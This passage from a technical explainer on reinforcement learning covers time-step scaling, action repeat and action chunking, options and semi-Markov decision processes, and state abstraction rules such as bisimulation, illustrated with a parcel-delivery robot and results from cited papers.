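Baird drew a new random state at every training step, so neither method had to explore, and the slowdown comes only from the shrinking differences between action values. Noise in the reward slowed learning further. With a time step of 0.1 and the highest noise level, Q-learning needed 13,183 training steps and advantage updating needed 1,902.

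Tallec and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks on simulated robots. Their baseline was DDPG, a Q-learning method for continuous actions. On a four-legged robot and a two-legged runner, its performance fell as the time step shrank. A neural version of advantage updating still performed fairly well at shorter time steps on the four-legged robot, a pendulum and a walker, but the result was less clear on the runner. They did not test PPO, the algorithm behind several of the robot-arm results above, but thought it might tolerate a change of time step with a suitable setup.

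### Rescaling the discount factor

By a common rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99 per decision, the parcel robot looks about 100 steps ahead, which is ten seconds at ten decisions per second but a tenth of a second at 1,000.

To keep the horizon fixed in real time, the designer has to set

γ_step = γ_second^δ

where γ_second is the discount over one second and δ is the step in seconds. Going from ten decisions per second to 1,000 divides the step by 100, so 0.99 becomes 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.9999. The horizon is then roughly 10,000 steps, which is again ten seconds.

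Rewards that build up over time, such as a penalty for energy use, must be multiplied by δ. Otherwise the robot incurs the penalty 100 times as often, and it outweighs the single reward for delivery. Tallec and colleagues show that their algorithm's learning rates must also shrink in proportion to δ. If they shrink more slowly, the network's parameters can grow without limit, and if they shrink faster, the parameters stop changing. A buffer of a million past steps also covers less time when the steps are shorter, holding 28 hours of driving at ten steps per second and 17 minutes at 1,000.

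Rescaling the discount factor does not restore the lost differences between actions. The DDPG agents that performed worse at small time steps already had a rescaled discount factor.

### Random movements cancel out

An untrained robot has to find the reward by chance. Suppose it drives at 1 metre per second and chooses left or right at random n times per second, so each choice moves it 1/n metres. The mean squares of independent movements add up, so after one second the mean squared displacement is n × (1/n)² = 1/n, and the typical (root-mean-square) displacement is 1/√n metres. That is 0.1 metres at 100 choices per second and 0.71 metres at two.

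The gap matters more over longer distances. At n choices per second, the typical displacement after t seconds is √(t/n) metres. It reaches five metres after 50 seconds at two choices per second, and after about 42 minutes at 100 choices per second.

Tallec and colleagues prove that if an agent usually follows its policy but takes a random action with some fixed probability, the randomness averages out as the time step shrinks, and in the limit the agent follows the same path every time. Longer commands fix this, and so does noise that persists across steps. If the random push drifts slowly instead of being redrawn at every step, a robot can lean left for a second or two while still making 100 decisions per second.

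### Action repeat in Atari games

The simplest way to make each command last longer is to repeat the same action for d steps. The discount factor per decision becomes γ^d, and the number of actions to choose from at each decision stays the same. A robot that can move in four directions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of ten moves, but only four if all ten moves must be the same.

Atari games run at 60 frames per second. DQN, the program that made deep Q-learning famous by playing them, held each action for four frames. According to *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021), the purpose was mainly to save computation. *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2015) showed that the number of frames skipped also affects how well agents learn. The experiments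 covered six games, with frame skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180.

Agents playing Seaquest, a submarine game, did best with a frame skip of 180, or one decision every three seconds. Agents playing Space Invaders and Beam Rider did best with a skip of 60. Low skips worked best in Pong and Breakout, where the player hits a moving ball with a paddle, and Breakout agents with a skip of 180 always scored 0.

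Braylan and colleagues evolved their networks by selecting high scorers, without computing any Q-values, so shrinking Q-value differences cannot explain their results. They suggest that committing to actions for longer produced a wider range of behaviour and made it easier to link actions to distant consequences. The best skip also depends on the learning method. An earlier evolutionary method had scored 2,508 on Seaquest without skipping any frames, more than the 2,258 that Braylan and colleagues got with a skip of 180. In *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016), raising the skip in Seaquest from 8 to 30 hardly changed one network's best score (2,064 and 2,093) and lowered another's from 2,284 to 2,044.

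Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues define a task's "price of inertia" as the most an agent can lose, over all states and actions, by taking an action twice instead of once before acting optimally. In an open corridor, continuing an action for an unwanted tenth of a second delays the parcel robot by 0.2 seconds. At the top of a staircase, it may destroy the robot. Because the price of inertia is a maximum, one staircase determines it for the whole building, even if the robot rarely goes near the stairs. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues use it to bound the loss from repeating actions, and show that the benefit of having fewer decisions to learn can outweigh this loss.

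A fixed number of repeats suits neither the corridor nor the staircase. Braylan and colleagues proposed letting the agent choose a duration along with each action, and *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016) had DQN learn the frame skip. A later method, FiGAR, chose from a wider range of durations and improved scores in many Atari games, according to Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues.

### Action chunks in robot policies

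Holding one command for a second is too crude for most arm movements. The commands in an action chunk can differ, so the arm can slow down and close its gripper within a single decision. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice, in which the policy predicts a chunk, the robot carries it out, and the policy predicts another from a new observation. If each command has seven numbers, a chunk of 16 commands is a single output of 112 numbers.

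The robot does not have to execute the whole chunk. π₀ is a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot commands. It learns to predict 50 commands but executes only the first 16 or 25, according to *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

It is not fully clear why chunks help policies that imitate demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) attributes part of the benefit to human behaviour that depends on more than the current state. If a person pauses for a second above a parcel before grasping it, the camera image stays the same throughout the pause. A policy that predicts one command at a time has no information about when the pause should end and may hover indefinitely, whereas a chunk can include both the pause and the grasp.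 Chunks also stop a policy from switching at every observation between two good plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

An intermediate chunk length usually works best. In *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated arm five instructions in a row and counted how many it completed before failing. The arm completed an average of 2.25 instructions with chunks of 1 command, 3.68 with chunks of 5, 3.35 with chunks of 12 and 0.70 with chunks of 20.

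Liang and colleagues varied only how many commands from each chunk the robot executed. They tested GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model trained on chunks of 16 commands, on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. Executing 2 commands at a time gave 47% success, 8 gave 61.2% and all 16 gave 59.7%. Executing 2 was slightly better than executing 16 for turning knobs and taps (59.4% versus 57.6%), but much worse for picking and placing (29.6% versus 42.1%).

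### Q-learning over whole chunks

Li and colleagues brought chunks into Q-learning to solve a problem of speed. In ordinary Q-learning, each update passes information about the reward back by one step:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

If each update passes reward information back only one step, a reward that comes 500 steps later takes a long time to affect the value of the first action. A common shortcut adds up h recorded rewards before using Q to estimate the rest, which passes the information back h steps at once. But the first action's value then also reflects any mistakes recorded in the steps that followed. Suppose that on a recorded trip the robot turned correctly at a junction and then wandered into a dead end. The shortcut lowers the value of the turn, even though the current policy would not have gone into the dead end.

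Their method, Q-chunking, gives a value to the whole chunk:

Q(sₜ, aₜ … aₜ₊ₕ₋₁) ← rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + γʰ Q(sₜ₊ₕ, next chunk)

The blame now falls on "turn and then wander", which is what the robot did. Li and colleagues call this update unbiased, but it is unbiased only if the recorded commands did not respond to chance events during the chunk. Suppose a person stepped left or right with equal probability, and a human operator always swerved the other way. Every recorded swerve to the right avoided a collision, so the chunk for swerving right gets a high value. A robot that commits to that chunk before the person moves will collide half the time.

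The main version of the method, QC, trains a policy to imitate chunks of five commands from recorded data. To act, it samples several chunks from this policy and executes the one with the highest Q-value. Li and colleagues trained it for a million steps on recorded data and another million with new experience. The 25 tasks were simulated manipulation problems with rare rewards. The table gives final success rates in percent, including rates for the two hardest groups of tasks, which involve three and four cubes.

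| Method | Three cubes | Four cubes | All 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFN (QC with single actions) | 23 | 12 | 63 |
| BFN with the multi-step shortcut | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| QC | 64 | 73 | 86 |
| FQL (another single-action method) | 18 | 3 | 58 |
| FQL with the multi-step shortcut | 1 | 36 | 57 |
| FQL with chunks | 53 | 77 | 86 |
| RLPD (no imitation, single actions) | 41 | 0 | 67 |
| RLPD with chunks | 11 | 7 | 61 |

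The shortcut alone did not improve the overall score, so passing rewards back faster cannot be the whole explanation. Chunks without imitation did not improve the overall score either. A random chunk of five commands is no more sensible than five random commands, whereas a chunk copied from a demonstration is purposeful movement. Early in training, the arm paused less and reached more places under QC than under BFN.

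Li and colleagues also varied the chunk length for FQL on the three-cube tasks. Performance rose up to a length of 10. With chunks of 25, FQL learned faster at first but ended with lower performance, and with chunks of 50 it never succeeded. The researchers suspect that either the arm reacted too slowly or such a long output was too hard to learn, but the experiment does not show which.

### What happens between observations

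If a car's policy issues commands in half-second chunks and a child runs into the road just after an observation, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres before its commands can respond to the child. For a hazard that appears at a random moment, the average distance is 5 metres. If computing the next chunk takes a tenth of a second, that adds 2 metres.

The controller below the policy keeps running during this time, but it only corrects deviations from its targets, so it will hold the commanded speed even as the car drives towards the child. Prediction errors can also build up within the chunk, as described above for step-wise increments.

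Liang and colleagues show a mild case on a real arm. With GR00T's default of 16 commands, the gripper sometimes hit the table because the commands that lowered it were based on an observation made too early to judge the height well.

### Adapting the chunk length

Adaptive Action Chunking sets how much of the predicted chunk to execute at each observation, and it needs no extra training. The policy generates 20 candidate chunks in parallel from the same observation. For each future step, the method computes the entropy of the candidates' commands, which is low when they agree and high when they are spread out. It then averages this entropy over the first h steps, for every possible h. Execution stops at the h where adding one more step would raise the average most, subject to a minimum length. Generating 20 candidates instead of one increases the computing time from 83 to 106 milliseconds.

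In a simulated task of moving a bowl onto a plate, the method chose long chunks while the gripper approached, short chunks around the grasp, and long chunks again while it carried the bowl. This pattern is desirable because an extra step of inertia does little harm in free space but a lot next to the bowl.

The method improves success only slightly in simulation. On the 24 kitchen tasks it scored 62.0%, compared with 59.7% for the default length of 16 commands and 61.2% for a fixed length of 8. With 2,400 trials per setting, the 0.8-point difference from the fixed length of 8 could easily be chance. On a real arm the method succeeded in 49 of 60 trials, compared with 40 of 60 for plain GR00T. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 6% of such comparisons, and the real-arm trials did not include a shorter fixed length. The clearest benefit is that nobody has to search for a good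 length for each task.

The entropy reflects how unsure the policy is about its next commands, not how likely the world is to change. In an empty corridor, all 20 candidates agree, so the parcel robot would commit to a long chunk and react slowly if someone opened a door. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) apply variable chunk lengths to Q-learning.

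### When a long step wins

Long steps work well when a fresh observation would rarely change the next command, as with the submarine in Seaquest or a gripper crossing empty space. The learner then makes fewer decisions and explores more widely. It needs shorter steps when something fast or fragile is close, such as the ball in Pong or the rim of a bowl. If the only problem is small differences in Q-values or jittery exploration, advantage updating or persistent noise is a better fix than a long step, because neither slows the robot's reactions.

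Safety can also limit how long a chunk lasts, independently of learning. Suppose people may step out half a metre in front of the parcel robot, which needs 0.2 metres to brake from 1 metre per second and 0.1 seconds to compute a new chunk. The robot travels 0.1 metres while computing, which leaves 0.2 metres, so a chunk can last at most 0.2 seconds. At ten commands per second, that is two commands, fewer than the five in QC's chunks. At half the speed, the braking distance falls to a quarter, and a chunk can last up to 0.8 seconds, or eight commands.

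## Whole behaviours as single actions

Unlike an action chunk, an option lets the parcel robot travel down a whole corridor on one decision and still react to people on the way.

### The three parts of an option

Sutton and colleagues define an option by

- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option
- an inner policy π, which gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option runs
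- a termination function β, which gives the probability that the option ends on reaching a given state

For the option "go to room B", the initiation set I could be every position in the corridor outside room B. The inner policy steers along the corridor and around people, and the termination probability β is 1 inside the room and 0 in the corridor. When the option ends, the upper policy chooses another.

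The initiation set limits which states the inner policy has to cover. A routine for docking with a battery charger only needs to work where the robot can see the charger. If β is 1 everywhere else, the option ends as soon as the robot loses sight of the charger.

An option that times out after 30 seconds depends on when it began as well as on the current state. Sutton and colleagues allow this by letting π and β depend on everything that has happened since the option started. Under this wider definition, an action chunk is an option whose actions depend only on how many steps have passed, not on what the robot observes. A primitive action is an option that always ends after one step, so a single policy can choose among both motor commands and whole trips.

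### Values when decisions differ in length

Suppose the robot starts option o in state s, and the option ends k steps later in state s′. The return from s is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ(rₖ₊₁ + γrₖ₊₂ + …)

The part in brackets is the return from s′. If the robot chooses the best available option from then on, the expected value of that part is the highest Q-value in s′. This gives the Bellman equation for an SMDP:

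Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′)]

When an option takes k steps, the discount on the next value is γᵏ instead of γ. Since k can vary, the calculation has to average γᵏ rather than k. With γ = 0.9, an option that takes 10 or 20 steps with equal probability multiplies the next value by an average of (0.9¹⁰ + 0.9²⁰)/2 = 0.235. Using the average duration of 15 steps would give 0.206.

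Sutton and colleagues prove that any MDP with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), so planning and learning methods for SMDPs apply to options. In the Q-learning version, when an option o started in state s ends in state s′ after k steps, the update moves Q(s, o) towards the discounted reward collected along the way plus γᵏ times the highest Q-value in s′.

For example, a path might have 30 steps, with a reward of 1 for the last step, γ = 0.99, and all values starting at 0. In each sweep, a planner updates the value of every state once, using the values from the previous sweep. With one-step actions, the first sweep gives a value of 1 to the state one step from the end, and the second gives 0.99 to the state before it. The start state gets its value of 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.747 only in the 30th sweep.

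Now suppose the planner has options that walk ten steps. The first sweep gives 0.99⁹ = 0.914 to the state ten steps from the end. The second gives 0.99¹⁰ × 0.914 = 0.826 to the state 20 steps from the end, and the third gives 0.747 to the start. The start gets the same value as it does with single steps, but after three sweeps instead of 30.

A planner that updated the states in order from the end of the path to the start, using each new value immediately, would need only one sweep even with one-step actions. But it would need the right order in advance, which is easy to find on a single path and much harder to find in a building with loops.

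### The four-rooms experiments

Sutton and colleagues tested options in a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. The agent could move up, down, left or right, but a third of the time it moved in one of the other three directions. In each room it also had two options, each of which followed the shortest path to one of the room's two doorways.

When the goal was in one of the doorways, two sweeps using primitive actions left most states with a value of zero, while two sweeps using the doorway options were enough to find the best policy for every state. Each sweep also took less computation, because the planner considered two options per state instead of four actions, and each option usually had two possible end states, while each action had four. The test measures only the benefit for planning, because the planner was given exact models of every option and did not need to explore. The comparison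 leaves out the effort of learning those models.

In a second test, the agents learned by Q-learning. Those with options reached the goal much sooner, even in their first episode. They had no learned values yet, so the advantage must have come from exploration. Random single moves largely cancel out, as in the corridor example above, but a randomly chosen doorway option takes the agent across a whole room.

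A third test removed the exploration benefit. The agent took only random primitive actions, but after each one it updated every doorway option that would have chosen the same action. The options' estimated values approached the correct ones even though the agent never selected an option. This method lets an agent learn about many options from one trip, while ordinary SMDP learning updates only the option that ran, and only when it ends. Sutton and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct values if the inner policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state, and if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

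The same doorway options worked unchanged for different goals. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) counts such reuse among the main benefits of hierarchy, along with better exploration and easier credit assignment. It compares options to software libraries, which make programs slower than hand-written machine code but make most large projects possible.

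### What options cost

When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, agents that had only the doorway options still learned quickly at first but ended up performing worse than the others. No option ended at the goal, so these agents could reach it only by chance while moving between doorways. Adding the four primitive actions fixed this, although the advantage over an agent without options was smaller than before.

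Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The robot never has to learn the motor control, but the skill may fail if a door sticks and needs a push and a jiggle. If the robot can only choose among skills, it then has no other way to open the door.

Keeping the primitive actions alongside the options has its own drawbacks. Suppose an agent in the four rooms picks at random from four moves and two doorway options. A third of its choices are options, so it makes only two single moves on average before heading for a doorway again. It crosses rooms often but rarely searches the corners. Klissarov and colleagues cite work from 2008 in which badly matched options made exploration far worse.

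Extra options can also slow down planning when the initial values are too high, according to a 1998 result that Sutton and colleagues mention. Suppose every state starts with a value of 100, γ is 0.9 and there are no rewards nearby. A single move then appears to be worth 90 and a ten-step option about 35. The planner takes the higher number, so the options don't bring the values down any faster, but it still has to evaluate them in every sweep.

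### Stopping an option early

The robot is on its way to room B when someone props open a door to a shorter route. If it treats the option as a single action, it has to finish the trip before it can choose again. It could instead decide whether to stop by comparing two values it already has: Q(s, o), the value of continuing with the current option, and V(s), the value of letting the upper policy choose again.

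Sutton and colleagues prove that a robot that stops an option whenever Q(s, o) < V(s) does at least as well from every state as one that always finishes its options, and strictly better from any state where it might stop early. To see why, suppose the robot can stop early only once and finishes every option after that. Stopping raises its expected return by V(s) − Q(s, o), and trips where it doesn't stop are unaffected. The same argument then applies to the next option, and so on.

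In their main example, a point moves across a plane in steps of 0.01, using seven controllers that each steer it straight to a landmark. Going from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. With early stopping, the point cuts the corners and needs 474, and the best possible route takes 425. Nothing in this example is random, so the landmark route is longer only because the point has to touch each landmark. In another example, a weight has to move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings it to a stop at position 1 and another at position 2. Completing both options takes over 200 steps because the weight has to halt halfway. With early stopping, it takes 121.

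The proof assumes that the Q-values are correct and that choosing again takes no time. If the errors in a learned Q-function are larger than the difference in value between two routes, a robot that reconsiders at every step may keep turning round. An upper policy such as a large language model may also take longer to choose than the robot needs to take a step.

### Training for commitment and acting with it

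Early stopping changes how the robot uses its options after training. Training itself also causes a loss, because the upper policy learned which options are best for a robot that always finishes them. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) separates the two losses with a small gridworld.

The agent walks round a rectangular corridor and receives a reward of −1 for each step. It can reach the goal by a short route of 12 steps or a long route of 14. Its options are to go to the cell exactly five steps away in either direction. Each route has a corner with a shortcut that works half the time, carrying the agent two cells further along on the short route and eight on the long route. The table gives the expected returns of the two upper policies.

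| Upper policy | Finishes every option | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best if the agent finishes every option | −12 | −11 |
| Best if the agent chooses again at every step | −14 | −8 |

The policy in the top row takes the short way. If the shortcut carries the agent past the cell it was heading for, an agent that finishes its options walks back to that cell, so it always needs 12 steps. An agent that chooses again continues towards the goal, so it needs only 10 steps half the time and 11 on average.

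The policy in the bottom row takes the long way. The agent steps onto the corner, and if the shortcut fails, it steps off and on again until the shortcut works. It takes one step to reach the corner, an average of two to retry, and five after the shortcut, for an average total of eight. If the agent has to finish its options, this policy is the worst. The shortcut takes the agent to the far end of the corridor, but it still has to reach a cell in the middle, so it walks back four cells. The trip then takes 14 steps with or without the shortcut.

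Choosing again at every step improves on the initial −12 by one step, and retraining with this rule in place gains three more. Early stopping alone therefore recovers only a quarter of the loss.

Liu and Jing prove that in a two-level hierarchy, an upper policy trained to finish its options never does worse by choosing again at every step, as long as it is optimal for the way it was trained. With more levels this can fail, as their counterexample shows, because a task in the middle of the hierarchy may have a different reward from the task above it.

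Suppose the parcel robot has three levels. The top level's objective is to deliver the parcel intact, the middle level's is to reach room B quickly, and the bottom level's is to follow a given route. The middle level picks the corridor because it is the fastest route. Halfway along, a door opens onto a faster but bumpy route. If the robot finishes each option before choosing another, it stays in the corridor. If the robot chooses again from the top at every step, the top level picks "go to room B" again, the middle level switches to the bumpy route, and the parcel breaks. The top level cannot prevent this because "stay in the corridor" is not one of its choices. Liu and Jing's guarantee does extend to deeper hierarchies if the top level can directly choose everything the levels below it can choose.

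They also tested learned options in a four-room grid with two kinds of randomness. In the "slip" version, a third of the agent's moves went to a random neighbouring cell, which could be the intended one. In the "teleport" version, a third of moves sent the agent to a random cell anywhere in the grid, and the other moves could still slip. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal late in training.

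| Setting | Trained to finish, finishes | Trained to finish, chooses again | Retrained upper policy, options frozen | Trained for choosing again throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| Slip, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Teleport, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 104.9 | 72.7 |
| Teleport, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.6 | 69.1 |

The agents in the last two columns also chose again at every step during the test. With eight options, retraining only the upper policy produced nearly all of the improvement. With four, most of the improvement required the options to keep learning too, so much of it probably came from better options rather than better choices among them. Results for four options also varied a lot between runs.

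Committing to options was still useful for collecting experience. The agents in the last column finished every option during training, but their upper policy learned values as if they could switch after each step. Agents that switched at every step from the start of training did worse. Liu and Jing point out that such frequent switching cuts options short, so the agent rarely sees where they lead and has little data for improving them.

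Outside gridworlds, the gain from choosing again depended strongly on the task. It raised a simulated four-legged robot's success rate from 49% to 72% in a randomised navigation task without retraining, and from 92% to 94% in the ordinary version. For a simulated two-legged runner, continuing training with a new choice at every step raised the average return by 0.5% with two options and 7% with eight. These gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

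### Where options come from

Sutton and colleagues wrote the doorway options by hand, but they also showed that an agent can learn the inner policies with ordinary Q-learning. For each option, the agent received a bonus of 1 for reaching the target doorway and 0 for leaving the room any other way. It learned all eight options together while moving at random. The designer still had to choose the target doorways, and finding such subgoals automatically is the problem of option discovery.

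Klissarov and colleagues group discovery methods by the data they use. Among the methods that learn from the agent's own experience, some look for bottlenecks, such as doorways, that many routes pass through. Some build a chain of options, each ending where the next can start. Others reward the agent for acquiring behaviours with clearly different outcomes, or adjust the options directly to increase the task reward.

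Some methods start from recordings of other agents. They may look for a hidden label, such as "heading for the lift", that makes a stretch of actions easier to predict. They can also treat a state that a recording happened to reach as if it had been the goal. The newest methods use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. A language model can judge the agent's progress, write the reward function for a new skill as code, or act as the policy.

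Learning options from the task reward alone often fails. If β is close to 1, an option ends after almost every step and is no better than a primitive action. If β is close to 0, the option rarely ends, and Liu and Jing note that learning it becomes about as hard as learning the whole task.

Discovering options also takes experience and computing time. If finding a set of options takes a million steps and they save 200,000 steps on each new task, the agent breaks even after five tasks. An agent with only one task to learn may be better off without them. Wen and colleagues (2020) proved that planning with subtasks can be optimal, but according to Liu and Jing the number of subtasks this requires grows exponentially.

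### Long-lasting actions inside a trained model

In December 2025, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google reported in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* that a model trained only to predict the next action can develop something like options internally. They trained such models on recordings of agents that visited coloured cells in a set order. In one environment the agent moved on a seven-by-seven grid, and in the other it controlled a simulated four-legged robot by setting the torques of its eight joints. The recordings contained the agents' observations and actions, but not rewards or the colour an agent was heading for.

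The researchers first looked for this missing information in the model's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In the grid model, a simple linear classifier could identify the agent's current subgoal from these numbers, and did so more accurately as the agent came closer to revealing where it was going.

They then tried to control the subgoal. For each one they trained a matrix U and used it to change the residual stream e in a middle layer:

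e ← e + Ue

With one matrix switched on, the model moved towards the corresponding colour and produced the individual movements itself. Switching the matrices on in the right order made it complete new combinations, in sequences longer than any in the recordings.

This still required people to label the subgoals. To remove that step, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce the matrices. At each step it proposes a new code z̃ₜ and mixes it with the previous one:

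zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

Another network turns the code zₜ into a matrix. The current matrix stays in place while βₜ is near 0 and is replaced when βₜ is near 1, so βₜ works like an option's termination function. The metacontroller was trained to improve the frozen model's action predictions, using each full recording, including future steps. A penalty limited how much information the codes could carry. The metacontroller learned to switch almost exactly when the agent changed subgoal, without being given the timing of those changes.

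For reinforcement learning, a policy that uses only past information replaces the part that used future information. This policy chooses a new code only when the metacontroller switches. The frozen model therefore becomes part of the environment, like the motor controllers described earlier.

The test tasks gave a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise. The grid task had 12 colours, compared with six in the recordings, and the robot task had four, compared with three. The recorded tasks contained none of the transitions between subgoals that the tests required.

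An agent that sampled one primitive action at a time from the pretrained model completed the sequence about once in a million attempts. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models, learned nothing in a million episodes, in which only about one success could be expected. The method that acted on the internal codes reached a high success rate in both environments.

Variants of the method help explain why it worked. When the researchers forced the metacontroller to switch at every step, the agent started with a comparatively high success rate but did not improve. Better exploration was therefore not enough, and the agent also needed fewer decisions to divide the credit among. When they trained the model and the metacontroller together instead of freezing the model first, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the beginning, and reinforcement learning failed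 too.

The tasks suited the method unusually well. Each was a sequence of separate subgoals, and the recordings came from agents that already knew how to reach them, so the metacontroller had to find structure that the researchers had built in. They tested one new sequence per environment and used small models trained from scratch. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest trying the method on reasoning in language models, where the boundaries between subgoals are much less clear.

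## Which differences between states can be ignored

Options reduce the number of decisions in a trip, while state abstractions group detailed states together so that the agent has fewer situations to tell apart. φ(s) denotes the group that contains the detailed state s. The agent's policy and Q-values then depend only on the group, so whatever the agent learns in one state applies immediately to every other state in that group.

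Suppose the parcel robot's state consists of its position (100 possibilities), its battery level (10) and the lighting in the building (20). That makes 100 × 10 × 20 = 20,000 states. With four actions, a table of Q-values has 80,000 entries, and the robot has to try every action in every state at least once to fill it in.

### Dropping the lighting or the battery level

If the designer drops the lighting, 1,000 states remain and the table shrinks to 4,000 entries. This loses nothing if the lighting affects neither the rewards nor the way the position and battery level change. But if the robot steers by camera and drifts off course in the dark, the agent needs to know about the lighting.

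Dropping the battery level puts a robot with a full battery and one with a nearly empty battery in the same group whenever their position and lighting match. The first should deliver its parcel and the second should recharge, but a policy that depends only on the group has to treat them alike.

The grouped state also loses the Markov property. Suppose each move uses one battery level, and the robot can't move at the lowest level. Its next move will work if it left the charger three moves ago, but it will stall if it left nine moves ago. The grouped state can be the same in both cases, so the history is a better basis for predicting what happens next than the state is. The agent could count its moves since the last charge, but that amounts to putting the battery level back into the state.

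Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Suppose the designer merges 2a and 2b. Taking action a in the merged state then leads to state 3 with a reward of 0 if the agent arrived by action a, and to state 4 with a reward of 1 if it arrived by action b.

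One can still build an MDP from the groups by averaging over the states in each. With equal weights, this model predicts a reward of 0.5 for action a in the merged state, a reward the agent never receives. The accurate weights depend on how often the agent arrives by each route, so they change as its policy changes, which complicates learning. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual guarantees for agents that learn a model of their environment did not cover agents that see only the groups.

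### Bisimulation

The strictest common rule for grouping is bisimulation. Two states may share a group only if, for every action,

- they give the same expected reward
- they have the same probability of leading to each group

The second condition concerns only which group of states an action leads to. The same move made in the dark and in daylight leads to different detailed states, but they belong to the same group if they differ only in lighting.

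*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that finds the coarsest grouping of this kind within any starting partition. It begins with large groups and splits them until both conditions hold. In a straight corridor of 100 positions, with a reward for entering the room at the end and a battery that never runs out, the reward separates the last position from the other 99. Of those 99, only the position before it leads there in a single move, so that position needs its own group, and the same reasoning then separates each earlier position in turn. The algorithm ends with 100 groups, one for each position, and never splits a group because of lighting or battery level.

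These groups preserve all the information needed to predict rewards for any sequence of actions. But the best action is the same in all 100 positions, so an agent that only has to choose good actions seems to need far fewer distinctions.

### Weaker rules

In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarise five rules for grouping states that they had compared in 2006. Each rule in the table permits every grouping that the rules above it permit, and possibly more.

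| States in a group must have the same | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of reaching each group | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| Q-values under every policy | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| Q* for every action | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| Best action and its value | Finds a best policy | Values may never settle, but the highest-valued action is still a best one |
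| Best action | May find a worse policy | May settle on a worse policy |

States with the same Q* can have different futures. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.9 now is worth the same as a reward of 1 one step later, so a state that leads to the first reward can have the same Q* as a state that leads to the second. Bisimulation separates these two states, but the rule based on Q* may merge them.

Grouping states by their best action and its value also ignores differences in what happens after a mistake. Suppose two positions are both five moves from room B, but one has a staircase behind it. Driving forward is the best action in both and has the same value, so they may share a group. The group's value for turning back is then an average of the values of a harmless detour and a fall, and it depends on how often the robot visits each position. A robot that sometimes explores at random can fall down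 the stairs and still be unable to learn which position they are behind.

The last rule fails in a less obvious way. Suppose the robot can be far from room B or near it, with γ = 0.9. It has two actions:

- "Drive" takes it from far to near with no reward. From near, it delivers the parcel for a reward of 1 and ends the trip.
- "Collect a can" earns 0.08 when far and leaves the robot there. When near, it earns 0.15 and takes the robot back to far.

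Driving is the best action in both places. From far, it is worth 0.9, while collecting a can first is worth 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.89. From near, driving is worth 1, while collecting a can first is worth 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.96.

Merging the two places with equal weights makes driving appear to earn 0.5 and end the trip half the time, so it appears to be worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.45) = 0.91. Collecting appears to earn 0.115 at every step forever, so it appears to be worth 0.115 / 0.1 = 1.15. The planner therefore collects cans and never delivers the parcel. That policy is actually worth only 0.8 from far.

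The groups can still represent the best policy, which is to always drive. The planner misses this policy because it uses averaged rewards and transitions. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may work anyway. A robot that tried each of the two fixed policies in the real building would find that driving earns more.

They also show that the rules can leave very different numbers of states. In their grid world, the state includes the agent's position, a colour and a counter, and the colour and counter each have d possible values. One action changes the colour and incurs a penalty that depends on the current colour, but it is never worth taking. With d = 10, the full problem has 100 states per position. The rule based on Q* leaves 10, because it must keep the colour to give that action the right value. The rule based on the best action and its value leaves one. A rule based only on the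 best action can also drop one of the two position coordinates, but planning with the remaining states then finds a worse policy.

Checking the rules based on Q* or the best action requires solving the task first. Walsh and colleagues do this for a few small tasks to learn which variables to drop in larger ones. Abel also cites a proof that finding the smallest valid grouping is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known.

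### Mixtures of groups

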